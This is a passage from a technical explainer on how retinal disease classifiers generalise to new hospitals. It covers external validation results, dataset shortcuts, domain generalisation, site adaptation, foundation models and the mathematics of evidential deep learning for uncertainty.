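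The model learned something that carried over to the second hospital. But the external test was easier than normal use at a new clinic, because the researchers had removed blurred and low-resolution images and used sampling to keep the mix of diseases consistent across the datasets. For example, the internal test set has 273 images of retinal detachment and 144 of severe short-sightedness, and the external set has 298 and 141. An unselected group of patients at another hospital would be unlikely to match so closely.

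The model did worse on the rare diseases, which is hard to see from its high accuracy figures. For persistent hyperplastic primary vitreous, a developmental disorder of the eye, external accuracy was 99.8%, but the model found only three of the seven cases. Since there were 1,812 images, it could have missed all seven and still been 99.6% accurate. AMD, which Duan and Tu class as common, had only 18 external images, and the model found 13 of them.

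External test sets can also contain shortcuts. Khosravi, Huck and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Models for Classifying Etiology of Retinal Hemorrhage*, trained two models on 597 images to classify bleeding in the retina as caused by injury or disease. The distinction can matter in court as well as in the clinic, since retinal bleeding may be evidence of child abuse. The models had AUCs of 0.98 and 0.96 on 2,661 images from five other collections.

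However, 306 of the 315 injury images came from two collections that contained no disease images. One showed newborns with bleeding from birth and the other showed abusive head trauma, while many of the disease images showed conditions that mainly affect adults. A model could therefore have scored well by recognising a young eye or a particular camera. The better model misclassified nine of the 306 images from the injury-only collections, but six of the nine injury images from collections that also contained disease images.

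Nine images are too few to prove that the models used a shortcut. All six misclassified images also showed a tear in the layer beneath the retina, and the models may have failed because that kind of injury was unfamiliar. Still, the AUC of 0.98 is weak evidence of how well the models would separate injury from disease among patients of the same age at one hospital.

The favourable studies differ too much to isolate why their models succeeded. Training on several sources probably helped Google's original model, since the rebuilt one performed worse. Careful image selection probably contributed in the Thai and ultra-widefield studies. Similar equipment probably matters too, since De Fauw and colleagues' OCT system failed badly on one unfamiliar scanner and recovered after partial retraining.

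### Why AUC can hold while sensitivity falls

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a clinic acts on whether each score is above or below a cut-off. If a new camera lowers every score but keeps the order, AUC stays the same and the model misses more disease at the same cut-off.

Suppose a model scores five diseased and five healthy eyes at its original hospital. At a new hospital, similar eyes get scores that are 30% lower. Both hospitals refer patients who score above 0.5.

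| | Original hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of diseased eyes | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.67, 0.60, 0.53, 0.46, 0.39 |
| Scores of healthy eyes | 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.42, 0.28, 0.21, 0.14, 0.07 |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity at 0.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Specificity at 0.5 | 80% | 100% |

At both hospitals, the diseased eye has the higher score in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy eye, so the AUC is 24/25, or 0.96. The new hospital could restore the original sensitivity and specificity by lowering its cut-off to 0.35, but it would need some labelled images of its own to find that cut-off.

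Published results for two commercial products may partly reflect this kind of shift. IDx-DR had 96.8% sensitivity and 87% specificity on Messidor-2, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Diagnosis of Retinal Diseases*. In its trial at ten American primary care sites, sensitivity was lower (87.2%) and specificity was higher (90.7%). *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* reports that EyeArt had higher sensitivity but lower specificity in London (98.2% and 60.2%) than in its clinical trial (96% and 88%). These comparisons can't show that a shift in scores was the cause, because the patients and reference standards also differed, and the software versions may have. Still, a product's advertised sensitivity and specificity may not apply at a new clinic.

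Changing the cut-off can't help much if a model ranks patients less accurately than before. The rebuilt Google model lost both sensitivity and specificity on Messidor-2, so changing the cut-off to recover one would have lowered the other further.

In the ultra-widefield study, AUC for retinal holes rose from 0.975 internally to 0.994 externally, while sensitivity fell from 84.3% to 78.4%. This can happen because the model chooses the highest-scoring of 16 categories. An image of a hole may get a higher "hole" score than nearly every image without one and still score higher for another disease. The drop in sensitivity could also be chance, because both sets contained few holes (the model found 70 of 83 internally and 69 of 88 externally).

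### How often models fail

Alharbi, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Eye Disease*, reviewed 270 studies of AI in eye care, including screening, diagnosis and treatment, and confirmed external testing in fewer than half of them (130, or 48.1%). Only 95 (35.2%) tested a model on a separate group of patients, at another site, prospectively or in routine care. The other 35 used something like a second public dataset or gave too little detail to classify. The 95 studies include retrospective tests at other hospitals, so the share of models tested prospectively is probably much lower than 35.2%.

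The worst external result in the review was an AUC of 0.380 for referable retinopathy. It came from a comparison of six services that build models automatically, in which others reached 0.93 to 0.94. An AUC below 0.5 means that, given one eye with referable retinopathy and one without, the model usually gave the higher disease score to the eye without it. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC only to 0.62, so swapped labels would not fully explain the poor result.

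Screening models often lose accuracy at new sites, particularly research models trained on one source. Commercial retinopathy products do not often miss advanced disease, and all eight systems tested in London detected nearly all of it. But a product in the veterans' study missed about a quarter of proliferative cases, which a clinic could not have known without testing it. Products can also fail by raising false alarms. NEC flagged 61.4% of the London patients who had no retinopathy, while MONA flagged 4.3%.

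The true failure rate could be higher than these studies suggest because companies chose whether to take part. Only five of the 23 companies that Lee and colleagues invited completed the study, and eight of 25 took part in the London study. Rudnicka and colleagues note that some companies may have declined because they feared poor results, and that those that accepted may have developed their systems on similar patients. Research groups can also be selective by publishing only the external tests that went well. Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in a meta-analysis that deep learning models did better overall than ophthalmologists, but call the result preliminary, partly because internal testing may have inflated it.

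How ungradable images are counted can change a product's apparent sensitivity as much as moving it to a new hospital. When Rudnicka and colleagues counted ungradable visits as cases that the software should flag, MONA's sensitivity fell from 84.2% to 75.2% overall and from 76.2% to 59.1% in patients aged 75 or over. EyeArt's overall sensitivity fell only from 98.2% to 97.8%. The published totals imply that about 5,600 visits were ungradable and that EyeArt flagged around 96% of them, compared with just over a third for MONA. The software may have read some of the ungradable photographs correctly, but the human graders could not confirm its answers, so a clinic using it would need a separate check on image quality.

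## Training models to work on unfamiliar data

Developers can try to prevent a loss of accuracy at new hospitals by changing how they train a model. Most methods address differences in how images look. A different grading rule is harder to prepare for, because only labels from the new hospital would reveal it.

| Method | What goes in | What training optimises | Shift it can address |
|---|---|---|---|
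| Augmentation | Labelled images and altered copies of them | Classification error on the altered copies | Colour, lighting, blur and framing |
| Pooling | Labelled images from several hospitals | Average classification error over all images | Differences that already exist among those hospitals |
| Domain generalisation | The same, often with a record of each image's source | Classification error plus a penalty, often for results that vary by source | Differences in appearance, and some shortcuts |
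| Site adaptation | Labelled images from old sites and unlabelled ones from the new site | Classification error plus the difference between old and new features | The new site's cameras and patients |
| Foundation models | Very many unlabelled images, then labelled ones | Filling in or matching parts of images, then classification error | Unfamiliar appearance, especially when labels are few |

### Leaving one dataset out

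Researchers often compare these methods using leave-one-dataset-out testing. With six datasets, they train a model on five and test it on the sixth, then repeat until each dataset has been the test set once, which gives six external results for every method. The left-out images must not influence any choice made during training, including when to stop.

*Towards Generalizable Diabetic Retinopathy Grading in Unseen Domains* (Che, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced GDRBench, a public benchmark built around this test. *Look at What Matters* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger comparison on a similar group of datasets. It used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement with the reference grades. This form of Cohen's kappa penalises errors by the square of their size, so grading a healthy eye (grade 0) as 4 counts 16 times as much as grading it as 1.

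### Standardisation and augmentation

Standardisation makes images more alike before they reach the model. For example, cropping away the black border removes differences in framing. Jebeli and colleagues' pipeline also subtracts a fixed average from the pixel values and divides the result by a fixed spread. This step treats every image identically, so it doesn't remove colour differences between cameras.

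Augmentation instead makes the training images more varied. The same pipeline randomly crops, flips, blurs and slightly rotates each image and alters its colours. Each image keeps its label, so training penalises the model if these changes alter its answer.

Che and colleagues designed an augmentation method for fundus photographs. It varies brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and sharpness, and simulates faults such as halos, holes, spots and blur. The colour and sharpness changes alone raised the average AUC on left-out datasets from 0.759 to 0.793, and the simulated faults alone raised it to 0.771.

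Augmentation mainly protects against changes that developers thought to imitate. When Zhang and colleagues blurred images from three left-out datasets, the kappa of an ordinary model fell by 0.053. Their model's kappa fell by only 0.004, because its training included a step that matched the features of clean and degraded copies. Without that step, it fell by 0.081. But the degraded copies had blur, noise and low resolution, the same three faults as in the test. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle other problems, such as haze from a cataract.

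### Pooling several hospitals' data

The simplest way to use images from several hospitals is to train on all of them together and minimise the average error. A cue that works at only one hospital then becomes less useful, because it causes errors at the others. But pooling can create a shortcut if each hospital supplies images of a different disease, as in Alutaibi and Alazmi's merged dataset.

In Che and colleagues' tests, an ordinary model had an average AUC of 0.759 after training on five datasets and 0.671 after training on one. The comparison is rough because the single-source tests included two extra datasets. The worst single source was FGADR, a set of retinopathy images. A model trained only on FGADR graded 5.6% of images from the other datasets correctly, while random guessing among five grades would get 20% right. Its AUC was 0.553, slightly better than chance, so it probably kept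 choosing grades that were rare in those datasets.

Large datasets and common grades can dominate the average error. To correct this, Che and colleagues gave each image a weight based on *q*, the frequency of its combination of dataset and grade:

$$w \propto \frac{1}{q^{\beta}}$$

Suppose one combination makes up 25% of the images and another makes up 1%. With β = 1, each image in the rare group counts 25 times as much as one in the common group, so a few unusual images could dominate training. With β = 0.5, it counts five times as much. On its own, this weighting raised the average AUC by only 0.01.

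### Domain generalisation

Domain generalisation methods try to learn features that work across sources, without using any images from the new site. One of them, VREx, penalises a model for doing much better at some sources than others. If *R₁* to *R_M* are the average errors on *M* datasets, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} R_m + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\ldots,R_M)$$

Suppose one model has errors of 0.10 and 0.50 at two hospitals, and another has errors of 0.30 and 0.35. Ordinary pooling selects the first because its average error is lower, at 0.300 versus 0.325. With β = 1, VREx's variance penalty raises these scores to 0.340 and 0.326, so VREx selects the second. VREx is used in the hope that a model with similar errors at every known hospital will also do reasonably well at an unknown one.

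Che and colleagues' method, GDRNet, combines their augmentation and weighting with a second training task. The model must produce similar features for two altered copies of the same photograph and different features for other photographs. Training on grades alone can push all images of one grade towards the same features and discard details of individual lesions, which may matter on unfamiliar data. The second task dominates at first, but its weight falls steadily to zero. GDRNet raised the average AUC on left-out datasets from 0.759 to 0.826. The gain was largest on FGADR (from 0.662 to 0.808) and smallest on IDRiD, an Indian dataset (from 0.823 to 0.840).

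Zhang and colleagues tried to make the grade depend on lesions. Their model learns 14 visual patterns for lesions and 16 for the background from images labelled only with a grade. Training discourages lesion patterns in healthy eyes and requires some in eyes graded 2 or above. The model scores how strongly each lesion pattern appears and computes the grade from a weighted sum of the 14 scores. It could still use a camera's notch as a shortcut, but only if one of the lesion patterns responded to notches.

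The table shows kappa on each left-out dataset in their comparison.

| Left-out dataset | Ordinary pooling | GDRNet | VREx | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGADR | 0.462 | 0.525 | 0.454 | 0.551 |
| APTOS | 0.795 | 0.759 | 0.823 | 0.846 |
| DDR | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.779 | 0.777 |
| IDRiD | 0.745 | 0.780 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Messidor-2 | 0.783 | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.849 |
| DeepDRiD | 0.740 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.755 |
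| Average | 0.710 | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.761 |

GDRNet's large advantage from 2023 almost disappeared in the newer study. The two studies used different measures, networks and image sizes, and one different dataset, so their results don't contradict each other. But the newer baseline may already have provided most of GDRNet's benefit. VREx was the best of the 13 existing methods Zhang and colleagues tested, but it scored only 0.015 higher than ordinary pooling, and five of the methods scored lower than pooling. An evidential model was among the better methods, at 0.723.

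The new method's gain of 0.051 is much larger than the standard deviation between repeated training runs, which was about 0.006. However, GDRNet also looked much better than other methods when its inventors tested it. Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild five of the methods they compared against because those had no public code, and they may have tuned their own method more carefully. An independent comparison would be more convincing.

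Scores depended more on the dataset than on the method. The best score on FGADR was lower than the worst score on any other dataset in the table.

### Adaptation to unlabelled images from the new site

A hospital usually has many images of its own before it has labels for them. Site adaptation uses these images to make the model's features similar at the old and new sites. One common approach minimises

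$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \left\lVert \bar{\phi}_{\text{old}} - \bar{\phi}_{\text{new}} \right\rVert^2$$

The first term is the classification error on labelled images from the old sites. The second, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the distance between the average features of the two sites after a transformation φ that also captures differences in their spread and shape. If a new camera makes every photograph slightly greener, the second term favors features that don't depend on the green tint.

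The method can do harm if the sites have different disease rates. Suppose 30% of patients at the old site have disease, but only 5% at the new one. If the two sites' features matched perfectly, 30% of the new patients would look like the old site's diseased patients. At least 25 of every 100 new patients would then be healthy but look diseased.

Another approach, self-training, trains the model on its own most confident answers at the new site, treating them as labels. This can reinforce mistakes if the model is confidently wrong, as retinopathy classifiers have been on images that did not show a retina. De Fauw and colleagues avoided both problems by labelling scans from the new device by hand. A hospital that adapts a model without labels will still need some labelled images to check the result.

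### Learning from partly labelled datasets

Most public eye datasets label only one or a few diseases. An image in a retinopathy dataset may also show glaucoma but have no glaucoma label. If developers merged such datasets and treated every missing label as "no disease", they would teach the model to overlook real disease.

*PSScreen* (Zheng and Liu, 2025) trained one model on six datasets whose labels together cover diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma, cataract, AMD, hypertensive retinopathy, severe short-sightedness and normal eyes. It marks each label as present, absent or unknown, and computes the ordinary classification error only for known labels.

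The model processes each image in two parallel streams. One computes features normally. The other randomly shifts and rescales them, in order to imitate the kind of change that another hospital's images might cause. Written descriptions of each disease help the model separate the features relevant to that disease from the rest. Training then does three things:

- It reduces the maximum mean discrepancy between the two streams' features for each disease.
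- For known labels, it makes the second stream's predictions match the first's.
- For unknown labels, it uses the first stream's prediction as a substitute label for the second, but only if the predicted probability is above 0.95 or below 0.05.

Substitute labels are unreliable early in training, so the third step starts only after five passes through the data.

Zheng and Liu tested the model on held-out images from its six training sources, on four unseen datasets, and on ODIR, another unseen dataset that labels all the diseases. The table gives average F1 and average kappa, both multiplied by 100. The baseline is a shared network with a separate output for each disease.

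| Model | Training sources (F1 / kappa) | Four unseen datasets (F1 / kappa) | ODIR (F1 / kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.6 / 75.0 | 62.4 / 44.2 | 56.7 / 27.7 |
| PSScreen | 84.2 / 76.8 | 65.9 / 50.9 | 64.1 / 39.8 |
| Model trained on ODIR itself | – | – | 69.8 / 52.6 |

PSScreen barely beat the baseline on familiar sources but clearly beat it on unfamiliar ones. On ODIR, it closed a little over half of the F1 gap between the baseline and a model trained on ODIR's own images. Its F1 was still 18 points lower on the four unseen datasets than on the training sources, although some of the unseen datasets may simply be harder.

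The gain also depended on the underlying network. With the older ResNet-101 network used for the main results, PSScreen raised kappa on the four unseen datasets by 6.7 points. With four newer networks, the gain was between 0.5 and 2.6 points. The gains on ODIR remained large, at 9.4 points or more.

Substitute labels improved F1 on the four unseen datasets only when combined with the other steps. On their own, they lowered it from 63.0 to 61.8, although they raised F1 on ODIR from 57.0 to 61.7. Adding the step that matches predictions for known labels raised F1 to 65.2 on the unseen datasets and 63.5 on ODIR.

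### Retinal foundation models

A foundation model learns from a large collection of unlabelled images before developers adapt it to a task. RETFound, the best-known retinal example, started from a network trained on 1.4 million everyday photographs. Its developers then trained one version on about 900,000 fundus photographs and another on about 730,000 OCT scans. They hid most of each image and trained the network to reconstruct the missing parts, which requires it to learn what vessels, discs and lesions usually look like.

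Meta trained DINOv2, a general-purpose alternative, on 142 million everyday images. During training, one network learns to match another network's summary of a different view of the same image. Developers can adapt either model by fine-tuning, which updates the whole network, or by linear probing, which trains only a new final layer.

*Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior...* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned both models on one dataset and tested them on another. The first six rows below are for retinopathy and the last two for glaucoma.

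| Trained on | Tested on | DINOv2-Large AUC | RETFound AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | IDRiD | 0.815 | 0.799 |
| APTOS | Messidor-2 | 0.817 | 0.725 |
| IDRiD | APTOS | 0.783 | 0.752 |
| IDRiD | Messidor-2 | 0.792 | 0.804 |
| Messidor-2 | APTOS | 0.750 | 0.807 |
| Messidor-2 | IDRiD | 0.748 | 0.769 |
| Glaucoma Fundus | PAPILA | 0.625 | 0.558 |
| PAPILA | Glaucoma Fundus | 0.634 | 0.686 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 models generally did better on external eye-disease tests, but DINOv2-Large and RETFound each did better on four of the eight tests, with average AUCs of 0.746 and 0.738 respectively. The better model sometimes changed when the training and test datasets were swapped, so neither kind of pretraining had a reliable advantage.

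Both models were much less accurate at classifying glaucoma on unfamiliar data. After training on Glaucoma Fundus, a South Korean dataset, they had AUCs of about 0.94 on its test images but no more than 0.625 on PAPILA, a Spanish dataset. The labels may explain part of the drop. Glaucoma Fundus labels eyes as having no, early or advanced glaucoma, whereas PAPILA uses no, suspected or definite glaucoma, and foundation models can't correct for this kind of difference.

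RETFound's developers later made a new version by training DINOv2 further on 904,000 retinal images. *Generalist versus Specialist Vision Foundation Models for Ocular Disease and Oculomics* (Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with general models, including the newer DINOv3, which was trained on about 1.7 billion images. On external eye-disease data, the models had similar AUCs, but the new RETFound had the highest F1, at 0.402, compared with 0.381 for DINOv3 and 0.367 for the original RETFound. Its advantage was clearer in predicting heart attacks, strokes and heart failure from retinal images, with an average external AUC of 0.599 against DINOv3's 0.549.

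Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, got a less favourable result for retinal pretraining. They tested frozen image models on ten fundus datasets, training only a final layer. General models had an average AUC of 0.828, while eye-specific models, including versions of RETFound, averaged 0.667. The gap was largest on a Brazilian dataset of mobile-phone photographs (0.754 against 0.592). Eye-specific models did better on only one of the nine datasets reported separately. The final layers were apparently trained on each dataset's own images, so the tests measure how useful the pretrained features are on different kinds of images and are not strictly external. Fine-tuning the whole network might narrow the gap.

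The same researchers fine-tuned language models that accept images on one of two Brazilian datasets, then tested them on the other datasets. Accuracy there rose by 0.012 on average, but the AUC rose by only 0.002, which could easily be chance. Fine-tuning had mostly changed how the models turned their scores into answers rather than how well they ranked patients.

*FusionFM* (2025) found that the retinal foundation model RetiZero generalised better to external data than the other eye-specific models tested, and attributed this partly to its diverse pretraining data. A retinal foundation model can therefore be a good starting point, but a developer would need to compare it with a general model on external images for the particular disease.

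### Diseases missing from the label list

All these methods can improve a model's choice among its existing diagnoses, but they don't add new ones. In Zhou and colleagues' models, as in most classifiers, the final layer has one output for each category, and softmax divides all the probability among those outputs. A retinopathy model must therefore assign one of its grades to an eye with an inherited retinal disease, even if it was trained on images from a hundred hospitals. RETFound may well have been trained on unlabelled images of the disease, and its features may even distinguish the disease from retinopathy, but the final layer still has no output for it.

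A model like PSScreen scores each disease separately, so it can give them all low scores. This avoids a false diagnosis, but a clinic might conclude that the eye is healthy.

Developers could add an "other disease" category. One of the datasets that Hou and colleagues used has such a category, with 100 images. But a model learns only what those examples look like, so it may still classify a disease that resembles none of them as something else.

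Models trained on both images and text are more flexible, because a user can add a diagnosis by typing its name, but they are not yet reliable enough to solve the problem. When Restrepo and colleagues tested such models on detecting glaucoma from a description alone, the average AUC was 0.541 for eye-specific models and 0.488 for general ones, both close to guessing. Somebody would also have to think of the right disease in advance.

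When the correct diagnosis is not on the software's list, the safest outcome is for the software to defer. To do that, it needs an uncertainty signal that can be high even when one listed diagnosis looks much more likely than the others.

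## How an evidential classifier computes its uncertainty

Softmax cannot assign probability to "none of these". Suppose a classifier with three possible diagnoses gives an image raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into a top probability of about 0.94. Doubling the scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises it to about 0.997. Neither calculation takes into account whether the image resembles the training data. An evidential classifier can use the same network but replaces softmax with a final step that also produces an uncertainty score.

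### Why softmax can be confident about unfamiliar images

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced the method in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018). To illustrate the problem, they gradually rotated an image of a handwritten 1 and gave it to an ordinary softmax classifier. The classifier assigned high probability to 2 when the rotation was between about 60 and 100 degrees, and to 5 when it was between 110 and 130 degrees.

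The same thing happens with eye images. In *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a softmax classifier to sort fundus photographs into nine categories. When they gave it OCT scans, it assigned some of them to one of those categories with high confidence.

Classifiers can be overconfident on unfamiliar images partly for a mathematical reason. Many image networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such a network becomes almost certain of one class if its input moves far enough in almost any direction. Beyond some distance, each raw score follows a straight line, so the gaps between scores keep growing and softmax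 pushes the top probability towards one. Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to make a classifier less confident, but it only increases the distance at which the network becomes almost certain.

The proof does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. But it does show that ordinary networks do not automatically give low confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

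### From raw scores to uncertainty

An evidential classifier first turns the raw score *z* for each class *k* into evidence, a non-negative number that represents support for that class. Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU for this step. Wang and colleagues used softplus, a smoother function:

$$e_k = \ln(1 + \exp(z_k))$$

Softplus barely changes large positive scores and turns large negative ones into numbers just above zero. The classifier then adds one to the evidence for each class and sums the results over all *K* classes:

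$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1 \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, and *S* is its total strength. The classifier uses them to compute a belief *b* and a probability *p* for each class, and a single uncertainty score *u* for the image:

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S} \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S} \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

For raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the evidence is 4.02, 1.31 and 0.69, and *S* is 9.02. The uncertainty score is therefore 3/9.02, or 0.33, and the top probability is 5.02/9.02, or 0.56. The table compares this with two other sets of scores.

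| Raw scores | Top softmax probability | Total evidence | Top evidential probability | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 6.02 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 8, 2, 0 | 0.997 | 10.82 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| −1, −4, −5 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

Each score in the last row is five lower than the corresponding score in the first, so softmax gives the same probabilities for both rows. The evidential classifier computes much less evidence from the lower scores, so its uncertainty rises from 0.33 to 0.90.

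Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, argue that this use of the scores' overall size is the main reason the method works. In their tests, replacing softmax probabilities with evidential ones in an otherwise ordinary loss improved OOD image detection by more than four points.

An evidential classifier can be less cautious than the lower probabilities in the table suggest, because training would lead it to produce different raw scores, often with evidence in the tens or hundreds for familiar images. The formulas also don't ensure that unfamiliar images get low scores. The network has to produce those low scores itself, usually after training only on familiar images, and several theoretical objections to the method are based on this.

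### Belief, uncertainty and the Dirichlet distribution

The formulas come from subjective logic, a system for reasoning with incomplete information. It builds on Dempster–Shafer theory, in which a person can assign some belief to a specific possibility and the rest to the whole set of possibilities. A doctor who is 80% committed to glaucoma and otherwise has no idea would assign 0.8 to glaucoma and 0.2 to "any of these". In an evidential classifier, *u* is that uncommitted share, and it always adds up to one with the beliefs:

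$$u + \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k = 1$$

Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes. If one class has a belief of 0.8 and the others have a belief of 0, *u* is 0.2 and *S* is 10/0.2, or 50. The evidence for the first class is then 0.8 × 50, or 40.

To get probabilities, the classifier divides the uncommitted share among the classes. As Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, explain, the general formula is

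$$p_k = b_k + a_k u$$

where *a* is the class's base rate, or its probability before anybody sees the image. Evidential classifiers normally give all classes the same base rate, 1/*K*. In the ten-class example, the first class gets 0.8 + 0.2/10, or 0.82. Equal base rates are a poor description of most screening programmes. A two-class model with no evidence at all would give a disease probability of 0.5, even at a clinic where only 5% of patients have the disease.

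The Dirichlet distribution expresses how settled the probabilities are. It gives each possible set of class probabilities a density proportional to

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$$

With no evidence, every α is one and all sets of class probabilities are equally plausible. As evidence accumulates, the distribution narrows around its average. For example, a two-class model with no evidence and one with evidence of 45 for each class both give each class a probability of 0.5, but the standard deviation around that figure is 0.29 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

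Evidence of 45 acts like 45 observations in favour of a class, and the 1 added to it acts like a single observation made in advance. The network learns to output the evidence value rather than counting examples, so a value of 45 does not mean that the training set contained 45 similar eyes.

The scale of *u* also depends on the number of classes. If a model has evidence of 40 for one class and none for the others, *u* is 0.05 with two classes, 0.18 with nine and 0.71 with a hundred. A clinic therefore can't use the same threshold for a two-class referral model and a nine-class diagnostic model. Chen and colleagues point out that subjective logic doesn't require adding exactly one per class. They replace the one with an adjustable constant λ, so that α = *e* + λ and *u* = λ*K*/*S*.

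### Rewarding evidence for the right class

A training image's label gives the correct diagnosis but not how much evidence the image should have. The network has to learn suitable amounts from a loss that compares its Dirichlet distribution with the label. Wang and colleagues used the expected cross-entropy, which averages the ordinary cross-entropy over every set of probabilities in the distribution. If *c* is the correct class, the average is

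$$\mathcal{L} = \psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_c)$$

where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. When both values are whole numbers, the loss is simply 1/α_c + 1/(α_c + 1) + … + 1/(*S* − 1). The table shows the loss for a nine-class model.

| Evidence for a training image | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.72 |
| 40 for the correct class | 0.18 |
| 80 for the correct class | 0.09 |
| 40 for one wrong class | 4.46 |

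The loss is lower when a model produces no evidence than when it produces strong evidence for the wrong diagnosis. But the loss keeps falling as evidence for the correct class increases, so training never reaches a point where more evidence stops helping.

Sensoy and colleagues tried this loss and found that it produced "excessively high belief masses" and less stable results. For their own experiments they chose the expected squared error:

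$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ (y_k - p_k)^2 + \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{S+1} \right]$$

Here *y* is one for the correct class and zero for the others. The first part measures the error in the probabilities, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. Chen and colleagues removed the variance term because it reaches zero only with infinite evidence, so it also encourages overconfidence.

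### Penalising evidence for wrong classes

These losses do too little to remove evidence for wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that treats a large circle as evidence for the digit zero. A six may contain a similar circle, but if the training set has few such sixes, reducing the evidence for zero could raise the loss on the zeros more than it lowers the loss on the sixes. The network may then keep producing some evidence for zero whenever an image contains such a circle.

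The losses can also correct large mistakes very slowly. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) shows this for a loss closely related to the expected cross-entropy. With ReLU or softplus, the gradient that reduces a large amount of evidence for a wrong class is about 1/*S*, so the correction weakens as that evidence grows. In a nine-class model where the other classes have no evidence, the gradient is 0.1 if the wrong class has evidence of 1, but only 0.011 if it has evidence of 80.

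Sensoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty. For each training image, they set the α of the correct class to one, which leaves only the evidence for wrong classes. They then measured how far the resulting distribution is from one with no evidence, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda_t \, \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde{\alpha}) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(1,\ldots,1)\big]$$

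In a nine-class model, evidence of 1 for a single wrong class adds a penalty of 0.37 at full weight. Evidence of 10 adds 5.0, and evidence of 45 adds 13.3.

The weight λ starts low and rises to one over the first ten passes through the training data:

$$\lambda_t = \min(1,\, t/10)$$

An untrained network gets many images wrong. If the penalty had its full weight from the start, the network might reduce its loss most easily by producing no evidence for those images, and it could get stuck doing so before it learned to classify them. Phasing in the penalty gives the network time to learn useful features first. Wang and colleagues also phase in the penalty, and they add another loss that rewards belief in the correct class.

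The penalty applies to every training image, including those the model classifies correctly, and pushes all evidence for wrong classes towards zero. Chen and colleagues argue that this is unreasonable when categories look alike. A haemorrhage can be evidence for more than one retinal disease, just as a badly written 3 contains some evidence for an 8.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small everyday photographs in ten classes. With the penalty, the standard evidential model had average total evidence of about 285 for familiar images and 29 for OOD images. Without it, the averages were about 1,172 and 471. The penalty increased the ratio between the two averages but slightly lowered the model's OOD detection score, from 84.5 to 82.3. Detection depends on how much the evidence values of the two groups overlap, which the averages don't show. The penalty was more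 useful when test images were noisy, so a developer of a screening model would probably have to test the model with and without it.

### Training images that end up with no evidence

A second problem is that a model using ReLU can fail to learn from the most difficult training images. If all the raw scores for an image are negative, ReLU sets its evidence to zero. A small change to any score then leaves the loss unchanged, so the model learns nothing from the image's label. The penalty on wrong-class evidence can make this more likely by pushing difficult images towards zero evidence.

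Pandey and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a small network on four handwritten digits. An ordinary softmax classifier learned all four, but the evidential version learned only two. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, an evidential model with ReLU reached about 36% accuracy, nearly 40 percentage points below a softmax model.

Softplus reduces the problem because its slope never reaches zero. But at a raw score of −4 the slope is only 0.018, so the model still learns very slowly from such an image. Pandey and colleagues recommend an exponential function instead, but for negative scores its slope is at most twice that of softplus, and the two slopes are nearly equal when scores are very low. Their more direct solution is an extra loss for images whose correct class has a negative raw score. It pushes that score up with a strength equal to *u*, so it has the most effect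 when there is no evidence.

In eye screening, the training images most likely to get no evidence are probably those of rare diseases or unusual cases. A developer would want the model to assign little evidence to a rare disease that was absent from the training set, but not to one that was labelled in it.

### Early tests of the method

Sensoy and colleagues found that their evidential model was about as accurate as other models on familiar images. It classified 99.3% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.4% for a softmax network. On five categories of everyday photographs, its accuracy was 83%, compared with 76% for softmax and 84% for the best alternatives. When the researchers ignored predictions with high *u*, accuracy on the rest rose, reaching 100% at the strictest thresholds.

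The researchers then tested the digit model on letters and the photograph model on five categories it had not seen. Since no answer could be correct, the ideal was to give every class the same probability. The evidential models came much closer to this than the alternatives, which included groups of separately trained networks. To compare the methods fairly, the researchers measured how evenly each one spread its probabilities instead of using *u*. The result shows that evidential training made the probabilities less confident, but it is only indirect evidence that *u* detects unfamiliar images.

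### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

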